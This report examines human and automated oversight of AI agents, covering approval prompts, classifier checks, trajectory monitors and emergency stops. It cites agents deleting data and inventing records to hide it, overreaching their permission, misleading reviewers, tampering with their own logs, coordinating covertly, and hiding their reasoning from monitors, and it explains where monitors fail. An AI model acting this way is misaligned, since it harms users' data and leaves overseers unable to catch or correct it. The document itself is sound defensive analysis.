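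The agent can make up for some of this by asking for clarification. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. But an agent that is confidently wrong won't ask. The storage agent, for example, would have no reason to check about backups it was sure nobody needed.

### What people can still do well

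A company gets more from its reviewers by saving their attention for decisions where review makes a difference. Setting limits is the most efficient of these, because removing a permission once covers every later call. But the habits of Claude Code's users show that people readily loosen limits that get in their way. Mitchell and colleagues recommend separating the person who oversees an agent from anyone who benefits when it gets approval. For example, the engineer who needs the space by Friday shouldn't be able to widen the credential.

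People also engage more with plans than with individual commands. Claude Code users reject many plans, and Anthropic found that they make about 70% of the planning decisions in a session but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry them out. They may then trust the plan too much. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, though the agent may not follow it.

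The company can guard against this by reviewing the finished work as a batch. Each morning, software could list everything the storage agent moved and mark any differences from the approved plan. Batch review also helps with harm that builds up over many steps. Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, describes an investor who gave Replit's coding agent strict instructions in capital letters. On the ninth day, the agent deleted 1,206 records and invented 4,000 fake users to hide the damage. Huang argues that someone reading a record of 47 approved operations may learn nothing about where they lead.

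Review of some actions can't wait until morning because nobody can undo them. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the tool calls made through its public API were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At 720 calls an hour, about six would be irreversible. A reviewer could check them in three minutes at thirty seconds each, and would have time to spend even five minutes on each. However, the estimate relies on a model's classification of the calls, and reviewing only the irreversible ones also depends on software sorting them correctly. If the software mistakes a permanent deletion for a reversible move, the reviewer won't be prompted to approve it.

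The form of the approval question also matters. Mitchell and colleagues suggest asking people to record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation. For example, a folder's owner could answer "When will you next need these files?" before learning that the agent wants to delete them. This takes longer than clicking "approve", which is partly intentional, though people may dislike it.

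In the storage company's pessimistic estimate, staff overlook half of the agent's mistakes and up to 5.5 needed files a year are lost for good. If owners had to confirm each deletion but caught only 13.6% of the mistakes, the maximum would fall to 4.7. Owners would have to catch at least 82% to bring it below one. They would probably do better than testers reading shell commands, since they know their own folders, but the company shouldn't assume they would do six times better.

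A company can check whether reviewers are still paying attention by planting known errors, which Mitchell and colleagues call canaries. For example, it could occasionally ask owners to confirm the deletion of a folder they obviously need, with the deletion disabled, and count how many refuse. If a reviewer misses canaries, the company could give them a break or assign someone else. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could misuse the results to judge performance. Staff may also learn to spot the planted requests without getting better at spotting real mistakes.

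Finally, people can audit a random sample of actions afterwards, so the agent doesn't have to wait. An agent that makes one call every five seconds makes 17,280 calls a day. Suppose 1% of them are bad and an auditor reads 120. By the formula for repeated test runs, an auditor who recognises every bad call has a 70% chance of finding at least one, but an auditor who recognises only 17% of them has an 18% chance. If only one call that day is bad, the sample has a 0.7% chance of including it. Audits can therefore find common problems, such as a habit of moving files that people still use, but they will usually miss a single catastrophic action and can't prevent it.

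### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. These are mainly systems used as safety components of regulated products or in sensitive areas such as education or the administration of justice. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but aren't necessarily high-risk. The storage agent would probably fall outside Article 14.

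The duty falls mainly on providers, who must design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. "As appropriate and proportionate", the people in charge must be able to do several things, which the storage agent can help to illustrate:

| What overseers must be able to do | What this might mean for the storage agent |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | A live record that someone has time to read |
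| Remain aware of automation bias | Training, and planted mistakes to test attention |
| Interpret its output correctly | A reason for each folder it moves |
| Decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output | The 30-day quarantine folder |
| Intervene or stop it in a safe state | A stop control that doesn't leave files half moved |

Companies that deploy these systems have lighter duties. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system. But Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act doesn't clearly oblige deployers to implement the oversight measures that providers specify. A provider could then design a good review screen that the deployer never uses.

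The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet, because amendments in 2026 delayed them to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that providers of agents can comply with Article 14. It assumes that people can follow what a system is doing in real time, halt it and reverse its actions. Agents may work too fast for people to follow, and some of their actions are irreversible. Someone must also specify in advance what should trigger an automatic shutdown, which is difficult when the action space is open-ended. Even where oversight is possible, its burden can cancel out the benefit of an agent that works by itself.

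The provisions that Gardhouse and colleagues quote, however, don't require a person to approve every action, so the gap between 720 calls and 120 reviews doesn't by itself make compliance impossible. A provider could reasonably argue that people oversee an agent effectively if they set its permissions, decide its irreversible steps and can stop it at any time. This is close to Anthropic's view that people need to be able to intervene when it matters.

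That argument fails for harms that happen faster than a person can react, such as an agent deleting a database in two seconds. For these, the provider would have to remove the agent's permission to take the action, delay the action or make it reversible. A provider may therefore be able to comply with Article 14 when an agent has narrow permissions, but not when the same model has unrestricted access.

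Huang points out that Article 14 of the Act also doesn't specify whether people must oversee individual operations or their combined outcome. A provider that shows a prompt for every command might claim to comply, although Anthropic's experiment suggests that many users would approve a dangerous command. Technical standards are supposed to clarify the duties for high-risk systems. Gardhouse and colleagues, who expected these standards by the end of 2026, note that existing ones don't yet adequately reflect how agents differ from other AI systems.

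## Automated checks before an action runs

Software can check actions as fast as an agent proposes them, without tiring. The best-documented example is auto mode, the classifier-based check that Claude Code now uses by default. Anthropic published the design and error rates in March 2026 and announced in October that most of its Claude apps would also adopt auto mode. In the experiment with paid testers, the classifier blocked about the same share of dangerous commands late in a session as early on.

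Anthropic based the design on a log it keeps of its own agents' misbehaviour. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (parallel versions of a program's code) from a shared server. Another uploaded an engineer's GitHub login token to an internal computing cluster. In each case the agent was trying to do its job but went further than the user wanted. The classifier mainly targets such overreach and honest mistakes, but blocking an action works just as well when an attacker's instructions caused it.

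### From proposal to decision

A proposed action goes through up to five steps:

1. Rules that the user or company has written come first. They can forbid an action or require a person to approve it, and according to Anthropic's documentation they apply before the classifier does anything.
2. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, run immediately. So do actions that match a narrow rule, such as one that allows a code formatter. Auto mode suspends broader rules, such as those that allow any Python program, because the riskiest commands would otherwise skip the classifier.
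3. Edits to files inside the project folder also run immediately, since version control lets the user review and undo them. Anthropic excludes certain protected locations from this.
4. A fast classifier reads everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project. It answers only yes or no, and its instructions tell it to block if in doubt.
5. If the fast stage blocks the action, the same model reads the same material again and reasons before it answers. The action runs if this second answer is favourable.

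If the second stage also blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach without working around the block. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. If it is running without a user to ask, it ends the session.

The storage agent works through a shell, so almost everything it does would reach the classifier. If it tried to empty the "tmp" folder, the classifier would first compare the command with more than twenty block rules. These cover destroying or leaking data, weakening security, relying on untrusted code or services, and bypassing review or interfering with other people's work. It would then look for an exception, and finally take the user's request into account. A company can change the rules and exceptions and list the systems it trusts. By default, the classifier trusts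 only the code repository the agent is working in.

### What the classifier reads

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations because a persuasive one ("the user implicitly approved this earlier") could mislead the classifier. It also removes the results of tool calls, since an attacker's text would enter through them. A separate program scans the results for planted instructions and adds a warning to what the agent reads.

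Anthropic also tested the classifier with other combinations of inputs. When it also received the explanations and results, it did worse on real cases of overreach. When it received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had clearly requested.

The drawback is that the classifier lacks facts the agent has. If the storage agent lists the folders and learns that somebody changed "old" yesterday, the classifier receives the request to free space and the command to delete "old", but not the date. Anthropic has since restored a few such facts. For example, before a command that could discard unsaved work, the classifier now gets the current state of the repository. It also checks whether code is about to go to a public or private destination. The agent doesn't write these facts, so they are less likely to reflect its bias.

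### Codex's check at the sandbox boundary

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparable system that OpenAI released for Codex in April 2026. Codex can act without review as long as it stays within what its sandbox allows. When it needs to do something the sandbox doesn't allow, such as reach a website or change a file elsewhere on the computer, a second agent decides whether it may.

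In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and asked the user after the other three. Under manual approval, the user would have faced 720 prompts.

| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| What runs without review | Read-only tools, narrow user rules, edits inside the project | Anything the sandbox allows |
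| What the reviewer reads | User's messages and tool calls | User's messages, the agent's visible updates, tool calls and their results |
| What stops the agent | 3 blocks in a row, or 20 in a session | 3 refusals in a row, or 10 in the last 50 reviews |

According to OpenAI's product documentation, *Auto-review*, the reviewer can also look up information, though it rarely does. It could find out this way that "old" had changed yesterday. But it also reads text that an attacker may have written, and Trębacz and colleagues report that testers sometimes misled it into approving commands. In their own tests, it missed 9.7% of synthetic overreaching actions.

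Codex's design relies more on the sandbox. Dangerous actions never reach the reviewer if a company draws the sandbox's boundary too wide, while a boundary that is too narrow sends the reviewer many routine requests. In the second case, OpenAI advises fixing the boundary instead of teaching the reviewer to approve the requests. Other developers have adopted designs closer to Claude Code's. For example, *Auto Mode*, the documentation for the coding agent Qwen Code, describes fixed rules followed by a two-stage classifier.

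### The first error rates

Anthropic measured false positives on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees. It measured false negatives on 52 real actions in which an agent overreached and on 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real calls) | Overreaching actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
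| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The slower stage removes about 95% of the false alarms, but it lets through some dangerous actions that the fast stage had blocked. Misses become about 2.6 times as common for overreaching actions and about 3.2 times as common for data leaks.

The 17% is the most relevant of these figures for everyday work, and it comes from very few cases. It corresponds to nine misses out of 52. A standard way to find the plausible range for the true rate is the Wilson interval,

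(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n),

where p is the share missed, n is the number of cases, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 9/52 and n = 52, the range is roughly 9% to 30%.

Even this range treats the 52 cases as a random sample of overreaching actions, but they come only from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. Overreaches that nobody noticed are therefore missing. If the actions people overlook are also harder for a classifier to recognise, the true miss rate is higher than the measured rate.

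### What the rates mean for a million actions

The number of errors also depends on how common dangerous actions are. Nobody has a good figure for this, but suppose it is one in 10,000. A million actions then include 100 dangerous ones, and

correct blocks = 100 × 0.83 = 83,

misses = 100 × 0.17 = 17,

false alarms = 999,900 × 0.004 ≈ 4,000.

About 49 of every 50 blocks would therefore stop something harmless, even though the classifier wrongly blocks only one harmless action in 250. The proportion changes quickly if dangerous actions are more common:

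| Share of actions that are dangerous | Correct blocks | Misses | False alarms | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 83 | 17 | about 4,000 | 2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 830 | 170 | about 4,000 | 17% |
| 1 in 100 | 8,300 | 1,700 | about 4,000 | 68% |

Auto mode can tolerate 4,000 false alarms per million actions because they go to the agent, which usually has to make just one more attempt after each. A person who received that many would soon stop reading them. The fast stage alone would produce about 85,000, so adding the slower stage avoids about 81,000 unnecessary blocks per million actions but results in about ten more misses.

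False alarms can still stop a long session. At a rate of 0.4%, an agent accumulates twenty false alarms in about 5,000 calls, or roughly seven hours at one call every five seconds. An agent working overnight could reach the limit without attempting anything dangerous, then wait for someone to come in.

Sixty agents that run around the clock and each make a call every five seconds take about a million actions a day. Under these assumptions, a company running them could expect about 17 misses a day, or 9 to 30 given the range above.

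### Later tests of auto mode

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. It gave Anthropic a set of attacks that the classifier had missed, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings. Apollo then retested the classifier, including on attacks it had not shared with Anthropic. Of these unshared attacks, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

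Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. This result includes the attacks Anthropic had studied, so it probably overstates the improvement somewhat, but the improvement on the withheld attacks shows that the changes did more than fix known cases. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless actions the strengthened classifier blocks, so readers can't tell how much of the gain came from identifying attacks more accurately and how much from blocking more actions overall.

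The comparison of flagged real sessions, which found severe unrequested harm in 6.3% with manual approval and 2.4% with auto mode, is harder to interpret. Users chose their own mode, and the percentages depend on which sessions Anthropic's safety systems flagged. Suppose each mode had the same total number of sessions, including 63 harmful ones that were all flagged. If the systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions in total, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though harm was equally common in both modes. The sample also covers only accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data.

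The model that graded these sessions also had to judge how explicitly the user had asked for each action, much as the classifier does before allowing one. If the two models make similar mistakes, the grader will wrongly accept some of the harmful actions the classifier let through, and auto mode will look safer than it is.

Anthropic also commissioned a test of prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in a web page or file to take control of the agent. Trajectory Labs ran 72 attacks ten times each. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models with no permission check, so there were almost no successful attacks for the check to prevent. The results for Codex are better evidence of what a reviewer can add. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with a version of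 Auto-review that OpenAI has since replaced.

### The test with 81% misses

In *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Anthropic warned at launch that the classifier might allow risky actions if the user's intent was ambiguous. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this with 128 requests in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. In one, the user asks the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" on a computing cluster where other jobs have similar names. Other requests involve deleting old branches or stored files, or restarting services. The requests vary in how specific they are, how many targets they cover and how much damage a mistake could do.

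A fixed policy determined which targets each request authorised. A language model compared the agent's 253 changes with the policy. It agreed with a human checker in 44 of 50 sampled cases.

| | Unauthorised changes | Of these, allowed | Authorised changes | Of these, blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier reviewed them | 91 | 64 (70.3%) | 69 | 22 (31.9%) |
| Project edits, no review | 51 | 51 (100%) | 42 | 0 |
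| All | 142 | 115 (81.0%) | 111 | 22 (19.8%) |

The 95% interval for the overall miss rate is 73.8% to 87.4%, far above the range for Anthropic's 52 cases. Part of the gap comes from the 93 changes the agent made by editing project files, which auto mode allows without review. Such edits are easy to undo in most software projects, but some of the files in this test recorded the state of jobs and stored data, so editing them could have the same effect as a command to cancel a job or delete data.

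That doesn't explain the 70.3% miss rate on changes the classifier did review. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the choice of cases. They deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets next to each other, whereas Anthropic collected accidental overreach from ordinary work. The classifier would need facts about the cluster to tell a user's job from a colleague's, and those facts are in the tool results it doesn't read. Making it stricter wouldn't solve this, since it already blocked almost a third of the authorised changes it reviewed.

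Ji and colleagues don't regard their result as contradicting Anthropic's, and they warn against applying it to ordinary use. They ran each request once, with one model, on the version of April 2026. A company's own miss rate would depend on how many of its dangerous actions come from unclear requests. If half of them do, and the two measured rates hold, the classifier would miss

0.5 × 17% + 0.5 × 70.3% ≈ 44%.

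The test also included a version with no permission check. The agent completed 29.7% of the tasks safely without auto mode and 32.8% with it, so the check made little difference on requests like these.

### Checking effects instead of commands

The full text of a command doesn't always reveal what it will do. Programmers often type "make clean" to remove temporary files, but the command runs whatever instructions it finds in another file. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, point out that the same command can delete temporary files in one project and all the source code in another.

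Their alternative, Caper, saves a snapshot of the agent's workspace and runs the command in a sandbox without network access. It records which files changed, which passwords or keys the command read and which connections it attempted. A reviewing model receives a short report of these effects along with the user's request. If the model approves, Caper keeps the result. Otherwise, it restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

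Wu and colleagues compared this with auto mode and other systems on 682 programming tasks. Harm occurred in 19.7% of tasks without any approval and 14.8% with auto mode. When they replaced Claude Code's built-in classifier with Caper, the harm rate fell to 10.0%. On 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool did hidden damage, it fell from 62.7% to 6.9%. They used another developer's agent and GPT-5.6 Luna as the reviewing model throughout, so these figures compare the two designs and don't measure the accuracy of the classifier that Anthropic's customers use.

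Each of the 102 tasks also had a harmless version with the same request and command. Without the report of effects, Caper's own reviewing model allowed harm in 17.6% of the dangerous tasks and blocked 61.8% of the harmless ones. With the report, it allowed harm in 7.8% and blocked 1.0%. The report reduced both kinds of error, whereas adjusting how cautious a classifier is reduces one kind and increases the other, as the two stages of auto mode show.

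Wu and colleagues tested their own system, partly on tasks they had built, and none of the tasks involved an attacker who knew how Caper worked. Caper also can't undo actions outside the sandbox. The storage agent deletes files in a remote cloud account, which a local snapshot doesn't cover, so the company would still need its quarantine folder. Like any check on single actions, Caper may allow every step of a sequence that is unacceptable as a whole.

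### Did the user agree to this?

A report of effects can show that a command will delete three folders, but not whether the user wants them deleted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user might say "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the agent then overwrites the code's shared history. The action is related to the request, but the user never mentioned overwriting anything. In other cases, the user had approved something similar earlier in the session.

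Under the classifier's instructions, the user authorises only what the request states, and anything the agent chooses for itself remains unauthorised until the user says otherwise. "Clean up my branches" doesn't permit the agent to delete a whole batch, and "can we fix this?" counts as a question rather than permission to act. Anthropic has tried to reduce the misses by rewording the instructions, but has found no change that does more good than harm.

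The storage agent shows why. "Free some space" names no folder, so a strict reading would block every deletion and make the agent useless, while a loose one would let it delete anything large. The engineer meant something in between, which depends on things the request leaves out, such as which records the company has to keep. The engineer may not have considered these either. If the folder belongs to another team, the engineer's consent may not be enough.

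Consent is even harder to trace when an agent passes work to a sub-agent. The sub-agent receives its instructions where a user's message would normally be, so everything in them looks authorised. Anthropic therefore runs the classifier when the main agent delegates the task, while the user's words are still available for comparison, and again on the sub-agent's record before the results go back.

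Developers can avoid some of this guesswork. Anthropic has made sending code or secrets to outsiders a "hard deny", which the classifier is meant to block even if the user asks for it. Codex lets a user approve an action that the reviewer has refused. According to OpenAI, the approval covers one retry of that exact action, and the reviewer checks the retry against its policy again. Because the user has agreed to a specific action, nobody has to infer consent from a general request. This brings back approval prompts, but few enough that a person might read them.

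The storage company could also write a more specific request, such as "move finished projects that nobody has opened for two years, except anything belonging to finance". A classifier could then check each action against those criteria, although it would still need data on which folders belong to finance.

The company's gain from a classifier depends heavily on the share of mistakes it misses. In its pessimistic estimate, the company loses up to 5.5 needed files a year. If a classifier checked each final deletion and missed 17% of the mistakes, the maximum would fall to about 0.9, just within the company's limit of one. At the 70.3% miss rate that Ji and colleagues measured, it would be about 3.9. "Free some space" looks much more like the requests they tested than like a clear instruction, so the company shouldn't rely on the lower figure until it has tested the classifier on its own folders.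 Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

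## Monitoring whole runs and stopping agents

A classifier that checks one action at a time can approve every step of a run that ends badly. Suppose the storage agent finds the company's contracts in a folder named "old" and a copy in "contracts_backup". At step 40 it moves the backup to quarantine because the originals are still in "old". At step 400 it moves "old" there too, because nobody has opened it for months and a folder listing from step 3 shows a backup. Either move would have been fine by itself, but together they cause the company to lose both copies after 30 days.

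After the trouble with its long-running model, OpenAI recommended also checking what outcome a run's actions are working towards. Chetan Arora of Monash University told The Indian Express that agents may gradually gain access to more tools and systems without anyone reassessing whether the original task still justifies that access.

### Reading the whole run

A trajectory monitor is usually another language model. It reads the user's instructions, what the agent has read and done so far, and any reasoning the agent wrote down. It then looks for signs that the agent is exceeding its authorised scope and rates how serious they are. Some monitors, such as the one OpenAI added for its long-running model, also pause the session until the user has checked whether the alarm was false.

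The severity rating determines how quickly people respond. At OpenAI, only the highest level, P0, pages the security team immediately, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026).

In the contracts example, the monitor would see both moves and could detect that the second depends on an outdated listing, but it would have to connect them across 360 steps. Unlike auto mode's classifier, the monitor also reads tool results, so text planted by an attacker can reach it.

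Reading the whole record again and again is expensive. Suppose each action adds 500 tokens to the record and a run has 1,000 actions. Reading the record once, at the end, takes 500,000 tokens. Reading all of it after every action takes

500 × (1 + 2 + … + 1,000) ≈ 250 million tokens.

Reading it after every 100 actions takes 2.75 million, which is far less but lets the agent take up to 100 actions between checks. Developers can reduce the computing needed by reusing earlier computation or having the monitor keep a summary, though a summary may omit a detail that matters later. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* reports that OpenAI has accepted a 20% increase in computing for its new safety monitoring.

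### OpenAI's internal monitoring

The best-known example of monitoring at scale is OpenAI's monitoring of the coding agents its own staff use. In *How we monitor internal coding agents for misalignment* (March 2026), OpenAI reported that it monitored 99.9% of this traffic. The monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of its most capable models at the time, and it reviewed each session within thirty minutes of its end. It had processed tens of millions of trajectories and raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts.

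If "tens of millions" means 20 million, 1,000 moderate alerts is one per 20,000 trajectories. People can review that many, since at ten minutes each they take about 167 hours. But a low number of alerts can mean that agents rarely misbehave, that the monitor misses a lot, or that OpenAI set a high bar for an alert.

OpenAI said that the monitor had flagged everything employees reported independently, as well as other cases. This is encouraging evidence about how much the monitor misses, but it is a fairly easy test, because employees report only what they happen to notice, and misbehaviour that is hard for a person to notice may also be hard for a model to notice.

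The unmonitored 0.1% came mainly from custom and local setups. If agents behaved the same way there as elsewhere, full coverage would have added about one alert to the 1,000. But custom setups are the most likely to have unusual permissions and missing safeguards, so the gap may matter more than its size suggests.

Coverage is only one of the conditions for catching a dangerous action. METR, as The Indian Express reports, described a monitor that reviews each action before it runs and listed four ways it could fail. The monitor might never receive the action, its criteria might not cover it, it might fail to recognise it, or a human reviewer might wrongly clear it. The same four failures apply to a monitor that reads whole runs, so

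P(caught) = P(monitor receives it) × P(criteria cover it) × P(monitor flags it) × P(person agrees),

where each probability assumes that the earlier conditions hold. With 99.9% coverage and an invented 90% for each of the others, the monitoring catches about 73% of dangerous actions. OpenAI has published the first figure but not the other three.

### How far an agent gets before it stops

Even an alert that is certain to come may come too late. The number of actions an agent can take after a mistake is

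actions per hour × hours until the agent stops.

At 720 actions an hour, the storage agent takes 360 actions in thirty minutes. OpenAI's thirty minutes began when the session ended, so any actions between a mistake and the end of the session also count. If the agent makes a mistake at the start of a four-hour session and begins another session straight after it, it will have taken 2,880 actions in the first session and 360 in the second by the time the review is due.

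| Monitoring arrangement | Longest delay | Actions before the agent stops |
|---|---|---|
| Review within 30 minutes of the session's end | 4.5 hours | 3,240 |
| Check every 10 minutes, and a person stops the agent within 15 minutes of an alert | 25 minutes | 300 |
| Check every 10 minutes, and the monitor pauses the agent itself | 10 minutes | 120 |

The table leaves out the time the monitor takes to read the record and, in the first row, the time people take to respond. Letting the monitor pause the agent saves 180 actions compared with waiting for a person, but each false alarm then interrupts someone's work.

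Delays can be far longer in practice. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by an executive at the security company Mitiga, cites a fabricated tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police in July 2026 and that nobody detected for 72 days. A monitor that reviews sessions within half an hour doesn't protect against an action it fails to flag.

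### What it takes to stop an agent

Closing the program that runs an agent doesn't necessarily stop what the agent started. A cloud service may still be carrying out a large deletion, sub-agents may still be working on their parts of the task, and a scheduled job may start at midnight.

Revoking the agent's credentials stops more of this at once, because it cuts off every part of the operation that uses them. But if the storage agent shares a credential with the payroll program, revoking it also stops payroll, and someone may hesitate to do that because of an alert. Some credentials also remain valid until they expire. A copied token with an hour left allows 720 more actions at the storage agent's usual speed. The TechRadar piece therefore recommends giving every agent a separate, short-lived credential that the company can revoke.

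Responders also have to find the other agents involved. During the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents communicated through unauthorised channels and exploited weaknesses in shared infrastructure, so stopping one agent would have left the others working with what it had found. In October 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and two security agencies published voluntary practices for organisations that train and test highly capable agents. According to Clubic's *Que faire si l'IA part en vrille ?*, the agencies recommend cutting off the agent automatically and, in serious cases, suspending the training or testing of similar agents until the safeguards are stronger.

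Rolling back means returning the affected systems to an earlier state. The simplest way is to restore a complete snapshot from before the run, but this also erases whatever staff have done since. If the storage agent ran for four hours on a working day, the company could lose four hours of other people's work. Restoring only the files the agent touched avoids this, but the company needs a reliable list of them. That list should come from the storage service's own log, because the agent might leave some files out of its report.

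Stopping an agent suddenly can also do damage. If the agent moves a folder by deleting the original and then writing the copy, stopping it halfway loses files. Writing and checking the copy before deleting the original means that a stop leaves a duplicate at worst.

Before restarting, the company has to look for anything the agent left behind. Clubic describes advice to disable the passwords and keys the agent may have used, rebuild the affected environments from verified versions, and search for hidden ways back in. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that operators should confirm the monitors, logs, network restrictions and shutdown mechanisms work. ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's term for AI.) This check is easy to skip when a deadline is close, but a stop control that nobody has tested since the last software update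 may no longer work.

### A precedent from automated trading

Participants in a NIST workshop warned that agents may fail faster than people can respond, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. Stock trading has had this problem for longer. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, an American brokerage, lost more than $460 million because of a 45-minute fault.

According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order against Knight, the firm had installed new code on seven of the eight servers that sent its customers' orders to the market. On the eighth, the new orders activated an obsolete function, which kept sending orders without registering that it had already traded enough shares. While handling 212 customer orders, Knight's system made more than four million trades, or about 1,500 a second. Knight lost roughly $10 million a minute while the fault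 lasted.

Before the market opened, Knight's internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight hadn't designed these as alerts and staff didn't generally read them. Once trading began, staff tried to fix the fault by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked, and those servers then started to fail in the same way.

Knight had also set a $2 million limit on the account that collected the unwanted positions, but hadn't connected it to any automated control on the firm's overall exposure. The Commission's 2010 market access rule already required such controls. A broker with direct access to an exchange must have systems that reject clearly erroneous orders and orders above preset credit or capital limits. With few exceptions, the broker must control these systems itself. Knight paid $12 million to settle the first case the Commission brought under the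 rule.

The storage company could set similar limits. Software outside the agent could cut off the credential once the agent has moved 50 folders or 500 gigabytes in a night, regardless of the agent's or the monitor's assessment. A fault could then move at most 50 folders that night, and the company can restore them from quarantine. If the company runs several agents, it also needs a limit on their total, because 60 agents with a limit of 50 folders each can move 3,000.

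The comparison is imperfect because a broker can express most of its risk in dollars, whereas one folder may matter more to the company than a thousand others. A cap on the number of folders moved would stop an agent that empties the whole store but not one that moves only this year's contracts.

Other limits could respond to a pattern of behaviour. When an OpenAI agent compiling public data on medical spending couldn't get into the Australian Medicare website by one route, it tried another. Arora argues that the system should have treated this as a warning sign. But stopping every agent that tries again would cause many false alarms, because agents in Claude Code and Codex are instructed to look for a safer approach after a refusal. Distinguishing a safer approach from another way of gaining the same forbidden access takes judgement, so the rule would reintroduce the errors of a classifier.

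### What nobody can undo

Stopping an agent prevents further actions, and a rollback reverses changes to systems the company controls. Neither can undo effects outside those systems, such as an email already sent or a file a stranger has seen. The company can ask the Philadelphia police to disregard a false tip, but they will already have spent time on it.

A rollback can't undo the spread of information an agent has published. OpenAI's long-running model had posted a method on GitHub, and one of the contest entries that used it came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which found the post while another company was testing the model. The first agent's mistake had therefore affected the work of another agent, which OpenAI did not control.

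Deletion can be just as final if no copy exists. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), a partly AI-generated entry in an incident database, describes reports that GPT-5.6 Sol deleted users' files and entire working databases without their consent. A monitor would have helped these users only if it acted before the delete command ran, but a backup that the agent couldn't reach would have helped even if the monitor was too slow.

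### What monitors miss

Arora lists four kinds of behaviour that current monitoring is likely to miss: slow, persistent attempts that never look dramatic enough to raise an alarm, coordination between agents, agents changing their own activity logs, and the use of permitted tools for unintended purposes.

A monitor that starts afresh with every session can miss harm that builds up slowly. A storage agent that moves three needed folders a night may never trigger an alert, but after a month it has moved 90, and the first of them are about to be deleted from quarantine. The company can look for this by adding up each agent's effects over weeks, which is easier to do from the storage service's log than from hundreds of separate trajectories.

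Coordination is hard to detect because each monitor normally reads only one agent's run. Arora says that none of the roughly 700 agents in the Hugging Face attack looked suspicious individually. The Next Web's *No monitoring system caught the German wiki* reports that OpenAI agents had made 15,000 edits to a German wiki and used it as a message board. Two outside researchers found the edits by searching the internet, although OpenAI already knew about the incident. A monitor for the whole group would need to combine all the agents' records and look for shared destinations or messages. When agents from different companies work together, no single company has all the records.

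Logs are reliable only if the agent can't change them. Arora says about one in five of the agents involved in the Hugging Face attack had tried to tamper with their own activity records. To guard against this, the storage service can write its own log, which the agent can't access, and the monitor can compare that log with the agent's record. A difference between the two would be a good reason to stop the agent.

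Another problem with using one language model to monitor another is that both may make the same mistakes. The US agencies recommend several monitors, ideally from different families of models, according to Clubic. If two monitors each miss 20% of dangerous runs and their mistakes are independent, both miss only 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. If they always miss the same runs, the figure stays at 20%. Two versions of one company's model probably share more mistakes than two models from different companies, but a company can find out how much two monitors' mistakes overlap only by testing both on the same runs.

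### When the reasoning is hard to read

Much of a monitor's evidence about an agent's intentions comes from the agent's chain of thought, the text a model writes while working out what to do. A command to delete "old" looks the same whether the agent believes a backup exists or has ignored a warning that it doesn't, but the chain of thought may show which is the case. Gizmodo notes that a 2025 paper co-written by OpenAI researchers called this way of monitoring valuable but "fragile".

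GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is harder to monitor in this way than earlier models. OpenAI's safety documentation reports a "substantial decrease" in how well the model's chain of thought reveals misbehaviour. According to The Stack, Astra often writes less and leaves out or weakens the evidence a monitor needs, and it is more likely than earlier models to write almost nothing.

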